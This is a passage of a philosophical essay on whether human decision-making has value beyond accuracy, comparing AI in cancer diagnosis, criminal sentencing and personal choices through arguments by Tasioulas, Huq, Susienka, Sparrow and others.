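# Whether It Matters That a Human Decides: Cancer Diagnosis, Criminal Sentencing and Personal Relationships

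## The question and the three cases

Moral and legal philosophers ask whether it matters that a human makes a decision when a machine could make it as well or better. Is anything of moral value lost if no person decides? Hospitals already use software that reads scans, and some courts use software that scores an offender's risk of committing another crime. Much of the public argument about such systems is instead about error, since the software may be biased or wrong and a person may catch the mistake.

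In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) compares the use of AI in cancer diagnosis and criminal sentencing. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and it makes little difference whether the diagnosis comes from a program or a physician. In sentencing, a robot judge might show less bias than a human judge and less noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. Even so, Tasioulas thinks that letting a robot pass sentence appears to sacrifice something, and he names reciprocity among fellow citizens as one of the values at risk.

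He hedged all of this with "intuitively", "may" and "appears". In the blog post that grew into the essay, republished in the Blog of the APA as *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence*, he called the reaction to the robot judge a "powerful intuition", which is a fair description. He reports a reaction that he expects readers to share, though it could be mistaken, and then looks for values that would justify it.

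A third case comes from private life and uses a setting from the work of the philosopher Michael Stocker. You are in hospital with a broken hip, and a friend is unsure whether to visit. She gives an AI system access to her calendar and to years of your messages, asks it what to do, and follows its recommendation to go. You get your visit, but it is less clear whether you get everything that a visit from a friend normally amounts to.

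Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives a similar example. He argues that in choosing a life partner we have reason to choose well and also reason to reach our own decision, even if a kindly parent or a government data analyst has better judgement about such things. But someone choosing a partner is choosing for her own life. In the hospital case, the person in the bed has the most at stake, and if the machine's involvement takes something away, both you and your friend lose it. The two examples may well depend on different values.

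### Reasons that depend on results, and reasons that do not

Few real decisions are made by a machine or a person alone. An *AI-assisted decision* is one to which both a machine's output and a person contribute, in any proportion. A doctor who asks a program for a second opinion makes one, and so does an official who approves two hundred outputs in a morning.

An *instrumental reason* for keeping a human decision-maker is one based on better results, such as fewer errors. The *inherent significance* of a human's deciding is its moral importance apart from any better results. Tasioulas uses the phrase for procedures generally, and opposes the view that a procedure matters only to the extent that it leads to a good decision or some other good outcome.

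A *process value* is a value that lies in how someone reaches a decision, whatever the decision is. The legal theorist Robert Summers argued for such values in a 1974 Cornell Law Review article, which later appeared in Polish as *Ocenianie i ulepszanie procedur prawnych* (2021). The idea is wider than inherent significance, and some process values give no reason to prefer a human decision-maker, so showing that process matters does not show that a person must decide. Transparency, for example, is a process value, and a published scoring rule could easily be more transparent than a magistrate who keeps his reasoning to himself.

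In practice people offer the two kinds of reason in one breath. Sir Geoffrey Vos is the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and he expects machines to decide many routine cases. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, nonetheless gave five reasons why humans will remain important to justice:

- Human judges will still have to make the final appellate decisions about people's basic legal rights.
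- People must go on developing legal principles as society changes.
- People help other people to understand and accept what a machine has decided.
- Justice depends on public confidence as much as on the precise outcomes.
- Lawyers will still have to explain a complicated world to their clients.

Everything on this list after the appellate decisions looks instrumental. Public confidence, for example, would count in favour of replacing judges if people came to trust machines more, and Vos himself told his audience that young people do not share their elders' hostility to machine-made judgments.

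The point about final appeals is the best candidate for inherent significance, though its grounds are mixed too. In an earlier speech, *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), Vos said that people have a fundamental human right to have other humans determine final outcomes. In the same passage he predicted that citizens will not accept a justice system delivered entirely by machines, which is a claim about public opinion and could stop being true. He would also let people give up the right by agreeing in advance to another method.

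### The equal-outcome comparison

Philosophers separate the two kinds of reason with a thought experiment, the *equal-outcome comparison*. They imagine the same case decided once by a human and once by a machine, with both reaching the same decision. Better results then cannot explain a preference for the human, so any remaining difference must lie in the process. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), relies on this comparison when she argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the system consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, an article on AI judges, uses the same comparison but argues instead that we expect judges to reach the right outcome for the right rationale, and that a machine working from statistical correlations and causal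 inferences will lack that rationale.

Human and automated courts can reach the same verdicts and still have different consequences. Tasioulas lists several side effects of automated courts. Lawyers and judges may lose skills they no longer practise, one style of legal reasoning may displace the rest, and people may come to feel that they have no part in the law. These are all results, even though they don't show up in individual cases. Anyone who compares the two kinds of court without holding these effects constant will attribute to the process a difference that comes from its consequences.

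In the first version of the cancer case, a radiologist reads a scan and reports a malignant tumour. In the second, a program classifies the same tumour as malignant. Treatment starts on the same day in both versions, and the same doctor breaks the news. It is hard to name anything the patient loses in the second version. Bruce Schneier's explanation, in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), is that whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, while what one ought to do is a question of judgement. The tumour is malignant or not regardless of who reads the scan. But both versions keep the doctor for the conversation, and without her the patient would lose more than a human diagnosis.

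In the sentencing case, a judge reads a burglar's file, hears him speak and gives him three years. In the other version, a program receives the same file and a transcript of what he said, and gives the same sentence with the same written reasons. Many people will feel that the second burglar has lost something but struggle to say what, since his sentence is neither harsher nor less accurate. Perhaps he lacks anyone who understands what three years will do to him, or anyone he can hold to account for imposing them. Someone who thinks only the quality of a decision matters will answer that he has lost nothing, and that the feeling is left over from a time when machines were bad at this.

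The hospital visit is the awkward case because its two outcomes may not be equal after all. Your friend arrives on Thursday at four, brings a novel and stays an hour. In one version she made up her own mind, and in the other she followed the recommendation. Even if you never find out which happened, and so can't be disappointed, the visit still seems worth less in the second version, or seems to be a different thing. You can fully describe a three-year sentence without mentioning who chose it. But if you wanted your friend to come because *she* thought she should, a description of the visit that leaves out who decided also leaves out what you wanted. This makes the distinction between process and outcome, on which the whole comparison depends, less clear.

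Even where the line is sharp, the comparison can show only whether something still matters once results are equal, not how much it matters. Tasioulas's robot judge is *better* than the human one, so his example is harder to defend than the case of the two burglars. Anyone who prefers the human judge there must hold that the loss of a human judge outweighs a reduction in biased sentences, and some defendants will spend extra months in prison because of that preference. Tasioulas accepts that how to balance the two is a further question.

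### The steps of a decision

The phrase "a human decides" covers at least five activities: gathering the facts, predicting (estimating what nobody can yet observe directly), weighing the values at stake, authorising the result, and telling the person affected.

| Step | Diagnosing cancer | Sentencing an offender | Visiting a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Taking the scan and the patient's history | Establishing what he did and in what circumstances | Finding out how you are |
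| Predicting | Estimating the chance that a lesion is malignant | Estimating the risk that he will reoffend | Guessing whether you want company |
| Weighing values | Settling how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found | Setting the gravity of the crime against remorse and public safety | Setting your need against her other commitments |
| Authorising | Signing the report | Passing sentence | Making up her mind to go |
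| Telling the person | Breaking the news | Pronouncing sentence in court | Letting you know that she is coming |

Other writers divide the decision differently. Paar (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Graz, divides the judge's task into finding the facts, assessing them legally and justifying the decision with reasons, and argues that AI falls short at all three. Susienka's main division is between prediction and what follows it. A model can estimate how a treatment will go or propose a sentence, but somebody then has to endorse that judgement for this particular person, carry it out and communicate it.

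A human may take some of these steps and not others. The American Arbitration Association has announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Work with the grain*, the machine evaluates the merits of the claims and prepares drafts, and a human reviews and tests them. So a machine first assesses who is right, and a person authorises the result. By contrast, when a criminal court uses a risk score, the program only predicts, and the judge is supposed to do everything else.

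A court may not be able to hand over prediction and keep it fully separate from the rest of its decision. In *Commentary On John Tasioulas* (2025), Justice Kristina Stern replies that assessing risk is itself a substantive task for courts, so even an algorithm that informs only part of the process raises questions about the whole. The use of COMPAS, an American program that scores the likelihood of reoffending, gives her some support. It was never meant to be used alone, but Susienka reports that courts have frequently used it that way.

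How a bail decision is described can settle in advance whether it matters that a human makes it. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book on noise, treat bail decisions as fundamentally predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. On that description, a good predictive program does nearly everything the decision requires. Tasioulas objects that this sidelines the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. In his view, most of the weighing remains after the prediction is made.

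Value judgements also affect the prediction itself. Susienka gives the example of a bank that uses a program to assess borrowers. The bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging each applicant correctly, and so choose a cut-off that turns away some people who would have repaid. A person weighed those values, but did so months earlier and without considering any particular applicant. Whether that makes the refusal of a given loan a human decision depends on why we want a human involved.

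Current law tends to make a cruder distinction. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which Vos quotes, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On its face, the word "solely" makes human involvement a yes-or-no matter. Vos's distinction between decisions that AI informs and decisions that AI takes is better, but it still doesn't specify which of the five steps the judge has kept.

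### Why improving machines sharpen the question

An instrumental reason for a human decision-maker holds only as long as the human improves the results. In medicine, some of those reasons are visibly weakening. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital reported that an OpenAI model had outperformed two experienced physicians in diagnosing real emergency patients from their records. None of the researchers took this as a case for replacing doctors, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). They pointed out that the model had only text, while a clinician also attends to images, sounds and a patient's manner. This is a sensible argument for keeping the doctor, but it is entirely instrumental and will weaken if later systems handle those inputs well.

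The gap was larger six months later. Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right answer in 83.2 per cent of 304 published case reports, against 36.1 per cent for doctors, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. It worked from prepared case files, and the doctors were generalists facing cases that specialists would normally handle, a limitation that Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) stresses. Qubit also notes that GPT-5, an older general-purpose model, scored 78.9 per cent without Microsoft's additions. Most of the performance therefore came from general progress in language models, which gives some reason to expect further improvement.

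Vos had no comparable trial to cite for the courts. He asked his audience to assume that AI will be able to decide civil and criminal cases at least as reliably as humans, and far more cheaply and quickly. He also saw a problem with the compromise of having judges decide with a machine's advice, because checking that advice takes up the time and money the machine was supposed to save. If he is right about reliability, the expense of keeping judges only to catch errors will become harder to justify each year, and the case for keeping them will have to rest on whatever inherent significance there is in a human deciding.

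## The case that only the quality of the decision matters

Someone who thinks that only the quality of a decision matters can still object to automated courts if they humiliate defendants or have the side effects that Tasioulas lists. But once she has counted every result, she sees no further reason to object. She argues that we set up hospitals and courts to do things for people, and if a machine does those things at least as well, keeping a human in the job makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

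### Outcome-thinking

Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the professions, calls this attitude *outcome-thinking*. In 2017 he told two thousand neurosurgeons that what patients really want is health, not neurosurgeons. Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, says that taxpayers likewise want their returns filed correctly, and litigants want their disputes resolved fairly and with finality.

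Susskind's main example is the oncologist. If scientists developed an affordable vaccine that prevented all cancers, nobody would restrict its use to protect the livelihood and self-esteem of oncologists, however much good they do today. He thinks professionals who insist that clients will always need a trusted human adviser are confusing means with ends. He also thinks they are wrong to take comfort from the tasks that machines can't perform, because a new system may reach the same outcome in another way. For example, no robot can deliver a closing speech, but an online court that works from written submissions doesn't need closing speeches.

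The vaccine example proves less than it seems to. It sets patients' health against the interests of the people who treat them, and the patients' health obviously matters more. But when a program passes sentence, the person who may lose something is the one being sentenced. A vaccine also removes the need for a diagnosis, so the example can't show whether it matters who makes one. Susskind's description of what litigants want has the same problem as the hospital visit, because how the court reached a resolution may be part of what makes it *fair*.

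Susskind admits that some processes may be valuable in themselves. He struggles to think of any, doubts that the courtroom is one, and leaves it to traditionalists to make the case. His challenge is reasonable, and Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has examined the main attempts to answer it.

### Huq on accuracy

Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), asks what could justify a legal right not to have a machine decide one's case. He concentrates on decisions that the state makes about large numbers of individuals, such as those on bail and welfare. People choose a program's training data and what it predicts, so people are already involved in every machine decision. Huq concludes that the right must mean human judgement after the program has classified someone, and then asks why judgement at that point should matter so much.

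One possible reason to want a human to decide is that people are entitled to an accurate decision and humans decide more accurately. Huq rejects both claims. American courts treat accuracy as a property of the whole system, which must keep its error rate acceptable, and even the criminal standard of proof allows some wrongful convictions. On tasks that humans and machines can both do, he thinks machines will often make fewer mistakes. He cites a study of domestic-violence arraignments which found that moving the decision from judges to a program could cut repeat offending among those released from 20 to 10 per cent.

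Huq acknowledges that some researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person. He also takes seriously the worry that a program's errors may fall more heavily on one race. But human errors can do the same, and humans can make more errors overall, so he treats the disparity as a question of equality that a right to a human decision wouldn't settle.

### Taking part and giving reasons

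People may also want to take part in a decision about themselves even if doing so doesn't change the result. Huq looks for this interest in American law, and the closest match he finds is a defendant's right to choose a lawyer or represent himself. Because most defendants let a lawyer speak for them, he thinks this right protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. The law is weak evidence on a moral question, as he partly concedes, because it may undervalue participation.

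Huq's argument about dignity is better. He challenges the common assumption that a human decision-maker shows people more respect. A machine would spare us being judged by a powerful stranger who goes through our failings, ranks us in a few minutes and may take a dislike to us. He suspects that the wish to deal with a person is a habit our children won't share, and says that for now it looks like "little more than an aesthetic preference". Some people want a human because they hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy.

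Huq is right that a hurried hearing can be degrading, but he compares human decision-making at its worst with a machine that works properly, which tells us little about a judge who takes the time to listen. The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan argues that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it lets them take part as responsible equals. In a footnote, Huq says he isn't sure he has a complete response, though he doesn't find the idea compelling. He has not refuted Allan's argument, which is one of the most important for inherent significance because it doesn't depend on better results.

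Taking part in a decision can also change the result. Huq borrows the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems natural to conclude that everyone in her position should be able to present the facts to a human.

Huq answers that a human review also affects everyone else who applies. A human reviewer will correct some of the machine's mistakes and add some of her own. If she adds more than she corrects, Huq calls the extra step "undue process". Reviewing only the refusals doesn't solve the problem, because undeserving applicants will appeal as well. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell them from the Catherines, who were wrongly refused. When she wrongly reverses a refusal,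 a benefit may go to the wrong person, or a dangerous defendant may go free.

Some evidence suggests that human discretion can make decisions less consistent and less accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and one study found that being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Other studies found that predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool.

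Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the system's advice just when they most need it. He wants decision-makers who recognise this weakness to commit in advance to following its advice.

The evidence is strongest for predictions, because later events show whether a probation officer was right to override a forecast. We can't check in the same way whether three years was the correct sentence for a burglar. Huq himself notes that differences between judges are a flaw only under some view of why we punish. So although the sentencing figures show that giving judges discretion made sentences less uniform, they don't show how many of those sentences were wrong.

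In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most strongly on a human decision-maker where the stakes are highest, despite good evidence that automation works there. This would be puzzling if higher stakes only made errors more harmful. But the value of having a person decide may also rise with the stakes, for example when a court takes away someone's liberty. If it does, lawmakers have a reason that Lobel's evidence doesn't bear on.

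### Reasoned and individual treatment

Some acts of the state are wrong because of how officials carry them out. An official who refuses a permit because of the applicant's race acts wrongly even if he also had lawful grounds for refusing it. A machine's decision may be wrong in a similar way, because it comes without reasons or treats someone merely as a member of a group.

Huq replies that the state often gives no reasons for its decisions. The police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually without explanation. Where the state does need good grounds for a decision, he thinks a program's designers have already supplied them by choosing its aim and the facts it uses.

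A judge may know all the facts and still be unsure what she ought to do, which philosophers call *normative uncertainty*. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the Fordham legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026) argues that a judge who responds rationally to this uncertainty will generally not write an opinion that matches how she reached her decision. If we require an explanation to match the real reasoning, even a conscientious human judge may not meet the requirement.

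On individual treatment, Huq points out that a program can use facts about the particular person, and that human judges generalise too. He sees no obvious objection to using statistics to predict what someone will do. Using them to establish what someone has already done is more difficult, and here he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose my laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While I am out, I believe that it is blue now because the odds favour it, but a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If we are both wrong, my mistake can be put down to chance, but hers probably points to a problem with her eyesight.

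A court that held people liable on odds like mine would be relying on evidence that would be the same whatever they had done. Huq concludes that such liability wouldn't deter anyone. He adds that deterrence is the state's concern and not the accused's, and that most government programs make predictions anyway. But he allows that machines may be unsuited to decisions whose main purpose is to assign blame. This is a large concession, because a court that sentences an offender is at least partly assigning blame.

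### Effects on society at large

The last ground is the effect of machine decisions on society. Human involvement slows the state down, which may be good if the state is sending drones to kill people. Machine learning also needs large amounts of data, so it may give governments and big companies even more power over individuals. Human judges can keep the law open to revision when a new case shows that a rule works badly.

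Huq shares some of these worries but thinks that an individual right is the wrong remedy. Such a right protects society only if individuals choose to use it, and he doubts that scattered and vulnerable people could use it to shift the balance of power. He thinks regular audits, or breaking up concentrations of power, would be more direct. He accepts that the wider benefits of human judgement might justify keeping a human decision-maker in some settings, depending on what other safeguards exist.

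### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision* in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual industry performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Under this right, Catherine Taylor could complain if a badly made system had classified her, but not just because a sound system had made one of its rare mistakes.

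Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports Huq in his essay *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He thinks we should compare human and machine decisions on every relevant dimension, and if the machine does better, this counts against any right to a human decision. He expects many people to welcome machine decisions. eBay, for example, settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used the system are reportedly more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. He suggests people may eventually claim a right to have a *machine* decide.

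Refund decisions are a poor basis for conclusions about prison sentences, however, because the eBay customer wants her money back and probably doesn't care what anyone at the company thinks of her conduct.

Cox objects that arguing this way requires knowing what a better decision is. Suppose the designers of a sentencing program think punishment should probably depend only on what offenders deserve, but that public safety might matter too. If they build in only the view they find more likely, the program will give safety no weight, even when two sentences are equally deserved and one protects the public better. It will also choose a slightly more deserved sentence over one that protects the public much better. A judge who shares the designers' uncertainty can take both views into account.

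Cox's objection applies to machines with fixed objectives and might not apply to a program that weighed several moral views. It is also an objection about quality, since Cox doubts that the machine's decisions will be better. If they are better, the objection is not a reason to prefer a human.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, reaches a blunter conclusion about existing law. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he considers the aims behind the European right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He would protect human agency at other points:

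- People *before* the loop would help to shape an automated system in advance.
- People *after* the loop could challenge its individual decisions.
- People *above* the loop would regularly review its wider effects.

He gives his reasons more fully in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), an outline for a seminar in New York. Regulators and courts across Europe disagree even about when a decision counts as fully automated. A single rule for consumer credit, healthcare, public services and employment will also be either too vague to apply consistently or too detailed to suit them all. These are good reasons to think that the right works badly as law, but they don't settle whether dignity ever requires a human decision, because a badly designed right can fail to protect something valuable.

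### A right that covers only some decisions

Huq asks for a *general* justification of a right to a human decision, and his arguments work best against a right that broad. A reason that applies only to blame, or only where the state takes away someone's liberty, can't support a right that also covers loan applications. But a right to be sentenced by a human needs only one reason that holds in sentencing, even if that reason fails everywhere else.

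The limits Huq himself places on machines leave room for such a right. He thinks machines are currently unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and accepts that many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. He also says the American right to a jury would probably prevent a machine from deciding the facts that bear on guilt. Americans have that right in criminal trials without any general theory of why ordinary people should make official decisions.

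Adams-Prassl also accepts narrower rules, and suggests that the law could ban automating particular decisions, such as dismissing an employee. The EU's recent directive on platform work already requires a human to make any decision to end a worker's contract or suspend their account.

Huq can fairly reply that narrowing a right doesn't justify it. Defenders of the right still have to give a justification and show that it holds in sentencing, where his points about hurried and hostile human judges fully apply. His exclusion of ethical decisions also helps the other side less than it may seem to, because his reason for it is instrumental and would no longer apply if machines learned to make such decisions well.

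### Weighing the loss, or forbidding it

Suppose that when a program passes sentence, outcomes improve by *G* but the process loses something of value, *P*. That loss could count against using the program in two ways.

On the weight model, the machine should decide whenever *G* is greater than *P*. Huq's argument about undue process has this form, since he asks whether the benefits of human review outweigh the additional errors. On the constraint model, no gain is large enough to justify letting the machine decide. The ban on decisions based on race is often understood as a constraint of this kind, which forbids an official to use an applicant's race even if it would make his predictions more accurate.

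An imaginary court sentences 1,000 burglars a year. Its judges give 120 of them six months too many and get the rest right. A program would make the same mistake in only 40 cases. We ignore cost and delay here, and assume that we know which sentences are correct, which Cox would dispute.

The program spares 80 people six months each, so *G* is 40 years of wrongful imprisonment, or 14,600 days. To compare *P* with this, we need to measure it in days too. Let *d* be the number of extra days in prison that a burglar could reasonably accept to have a human sentence him. If *d* is the same for everyone, *P* is 1,000 × *d* days, and *G* and *P* are equal when *d* is 14.6.

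On the weight model, the program should replace the judges if being sentenced by a human is worth less than about two weeks in prison to each burglar, and the judges should stay if it is worth more. Anyone who accepts the model must accept that such a figure exists, even if nobody can state it precisely.

Better programs raise *G*, but only up to a limit. A perfect program would spare all 120 people, so *G* can be at most 21,900 days and the break-even point at most 21.9 days. Above that figure, the weight model makes the human judges preferable to any program. The limit depends on the human judges' mistakes, so it is lower where they decide better.

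On the constraint model, these numbers don't matter. The court must keep its human judges whether the program would spare 80 people or all 120. It may still let them use the program for advice, as long as a judge really decides. This is hard to justify to the 80 burglars who serve an extra six months. They are supposed to benefit from having a human judge, but many of them would presumably rather be released earlier. If the constraint exists for their sake, it seems that they should be able to waive it. If they can't, it must also protect someone else, perhaps citizens in general, and its defenders need to explain how.

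*P* could also be negative, which complicates the weight model. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the republican idea that people are unfree when they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person is kind. An official with discretion has this sort of power. They argue that because a program has no will of its own, giving it the decision makes citizens freer and more equal. On their view, replacing a judge with a program brings some gain in itself, so the program could be the better choice even if its sentences were no more accurate.

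The obvious objection is that a program carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that general rules fixed in advance are still better than an official's choice in each case, especially if citizens control the rules and can contest the results. They also consider the possibility that a valuable relationship with the people in power matters, as well as freedom from their whims. If so, *P* is a net figure, and we can't tell even whether it is positive without an account of what a human judge can give the person in front of her.

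## Recognition: being judged by someone who grasps what is at stake

Susienka thinks a human judge can give a defendant recognition, which a program can't. The judge sees what the sentence will do to his life and takes responsibility for imposing it. If this is right, the burglar sentenced by a program has lost something, even though he serves the same three years.

### What recognition respect is

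The American philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the term *recognition respect* in 1977 to separate two attitudes that are both called respect. *Appraisal respect* is thinking well of someone's character or conduct, so people can earn it and lose it. *Recognition respect* is a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to limit one's conduct accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that we can have it for laws, dangerous things or someone's feelings. When we have it for persons as such, the relevant fact is that they are persons, and everyone has an equal claim to it whatever they have done.

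A judge may think very little of a burglar and tell him so, but she still owes him recognition respect, which means she may not humiliate him or treat his liberty as worthless. She may punish him, and some philosophers think punishing a wrongdoer can show him more respect than treating him as if he weren't responsible for what he did.

Respect of this kind is an attitude as well as a way of behaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who looks down on adults but behaves respectfully towards a friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car. Similarly, an offender might be given the right sentence, politely delivered, without being respected.

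### Susienka's argument

Susienka doesn't number her premises, but her argument comes to this:

1. We owe every person recognition respect.
2. When a decision touches someone's life or liberty, and the person responsible for it already has duties towards him, recognition respect requires a moral agent to own the decision.
3. An AI system can't own a decision in this way.
4. So leaving such a decision to an AI system wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

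The second premise is the most interesting part of the argument. Susienka uses *bearing the moral weight* to mean owning a decision while grasping what it means for the person affected. A judge who reads out a sentence chosen by a program without making it her own doesn't bear the weight, and neither does one who suppresses her own view because she assumes the machine knows best. Susienka's examples of weighty decisions are sentencing someone to life in prison and refusing to pay for life-saving treatment. She expects such decisions to trouble whoever makes them, and thinks something has gone wrong with anyone who feels nothing.

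One could reply that a fair program would treat all defendants alike, which is one way of treating them as equals. She accepts that it would treat them alike. But by recognition she means being judged by someone who sees the defendant as a human being of equal worth in a vulnerable position, and no defendant would have such a judge.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Darwall's definition concerns how people deliberate when deciding what to do about a person, and it doesn't imply that somebody must be deciding. A state could apparently avoid disrespectful deliberation by having nobody deliberate at all.

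Susienka fills this gap with the duties that come with particular roles. A judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her court, and a doctor owes care to her patients, so either would fail in her duty by handing the decision to a program. This argument works well for courts that have judges. In a country where programs had always sentenced offenders, no judge would be neglecting anyone, and Susienka would have to rely on what citizens owe each other in general, which is much vaguer.

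Susienka also leaves it unclear how serious she thinks the wrong is. In her abstract, she says that a machine decision would in some cases itself be an injustice, which sounds like the constraint model. In her conclusion, she accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, for example when the alternative is a long delay, which is closer to the weight model. She leaves the question of which decisions deserve protection to public debate.

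### When somebody can be blamed

People often object to machine decisions because nobody can fairly be blamed when they go wrong. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Susienka shares this worry but says her own objection is different, because it remains even when the decision is right.

Suppose a government makes a named minister answerable for every sentence that a program passes and pays generous compensation for every mistake. That would close the responsibility gap. But the minister will never hear of our burglar unless something goes wrong, so nobody has considered what three years will mean for him. Better auditing, stricter liability or a human overseer who is there only to take the blame wouldn't change this.

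### The people who hand the decision over

Susienka's second argument concerns the dignity of those who give up deciding. She borrows the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that a democracy depends on its citizens' sense of *effective responsibility*, the feeling that the shape of their society is partly up to them. Dewey thought that people lose this feeling when they are made to feel shut out. Susienka expects something similar if AI systems work out what we want from our data and then act on our behalf. We would get less practice at making moral decisions and have less faith that other people can make them.

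Her best support comes from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who must impose a fixed penalty on one person after another may come to think the penalty too harsh, and a jury may refuse to convict under a law it finds unjust. A program could apply existing law just as well, but then nobody would have to face what the law does to people.

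This argument is a weaker case for *inherent* significance than the first, though. Susienka's prediction that citizens would lose these capacities is a causal claim, plausible but supported by little evidence. She thinks there is a loss even in a single case, but expects most of the damage to come from a general practice, which makes it look much like the side effects on Tasioulas's list. Citizens also already leave sentencing to a small number of professional judges without obviously degrading themselves, and they could exercise their judgement by deciding which rules a program should follow.

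The second argument helps explain why an offender couldn't waive his right to a human judge, which was a problem for the constraint model if the right existed for his sake. Other citizens' sense of responsibility is at stake, and he can't waive the right on their behalf. Susienka, however, doesn't want to prevent people from having AI judges if they want them, and mentions people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment.

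### Moral judgement and the right reasons

For the third premise, that an AI system can't own a decision, Susienka draws on the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without direct human control. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections to these weapons that no technical improvement could remove. Their first, as the blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs it, has two premises:

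1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.

It follows that machines can't exercise moral judgement. The second premise draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are part of moral judgement at all.

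The first premise is the weaker one. *Should we stop killer robots?* points out that a machine might infer its own principles from a large set of examples, without a programmer stating them, or might run an emulation of a human brain. Today's language models also learn from examples, so whatever they lack can't be explained by their designers' failure to write down all of morality.

The same post gives a hypothetical comparison that also challenges the conclusion. A human soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Most of us would find it hard to insist on the soldier, especially if we were at risk of being hit by mistake.

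Purves and his colleagues answer with their second objection, that a machine can't act for the right reasons. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who does what he should but is unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war even if he never chose a wrong target. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, stresses that the objection is meant to hold even if machines come to make moral decisions as good as ours, though he thinks the argument is unsound. Purves and his colleagues don't treat the objection as decisive, since much better results could outweigh it.

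The reason they give may not explain the unease. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to say why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. We may distrust the sociopath because we doubt he will keep behaving well, which is an instrumental worry. When we compare cases with equal outcomes, we are supposed to set this worry aside, but it is hard to be sure that we have.

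### Sparrow on why ethics is personal

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) bases his argument on the nature of ethics, not the limits of software. He imagines a man named Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, follows its recommendation and sleeps well that night.

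Sparrow expects us to find this shallow. He contrasts Adam with Charles, whose car is making a funny noise and who acts on a mechanic's diagnosis without further thought. Charles isn't being shallow, because a mechanical problem is the same for anyone who looks at it, and it makes no difference who solves it. Adam's dilemma, however, is his own. If he later decides he chose wrongly, his remorse will be about what he did, and having taken the best advice available won't help.

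Sparrow also thinks that a moral claim gets some of its force from the life of the person who makes it, an idea he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. A remark about grief may be profound from someone who has lived through it but banal on a tea towel. People with *moral authority* stand behind their words, and we can tell them from the merely glib by how they have lived and by their faces and voices. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks we could never tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and he concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish.

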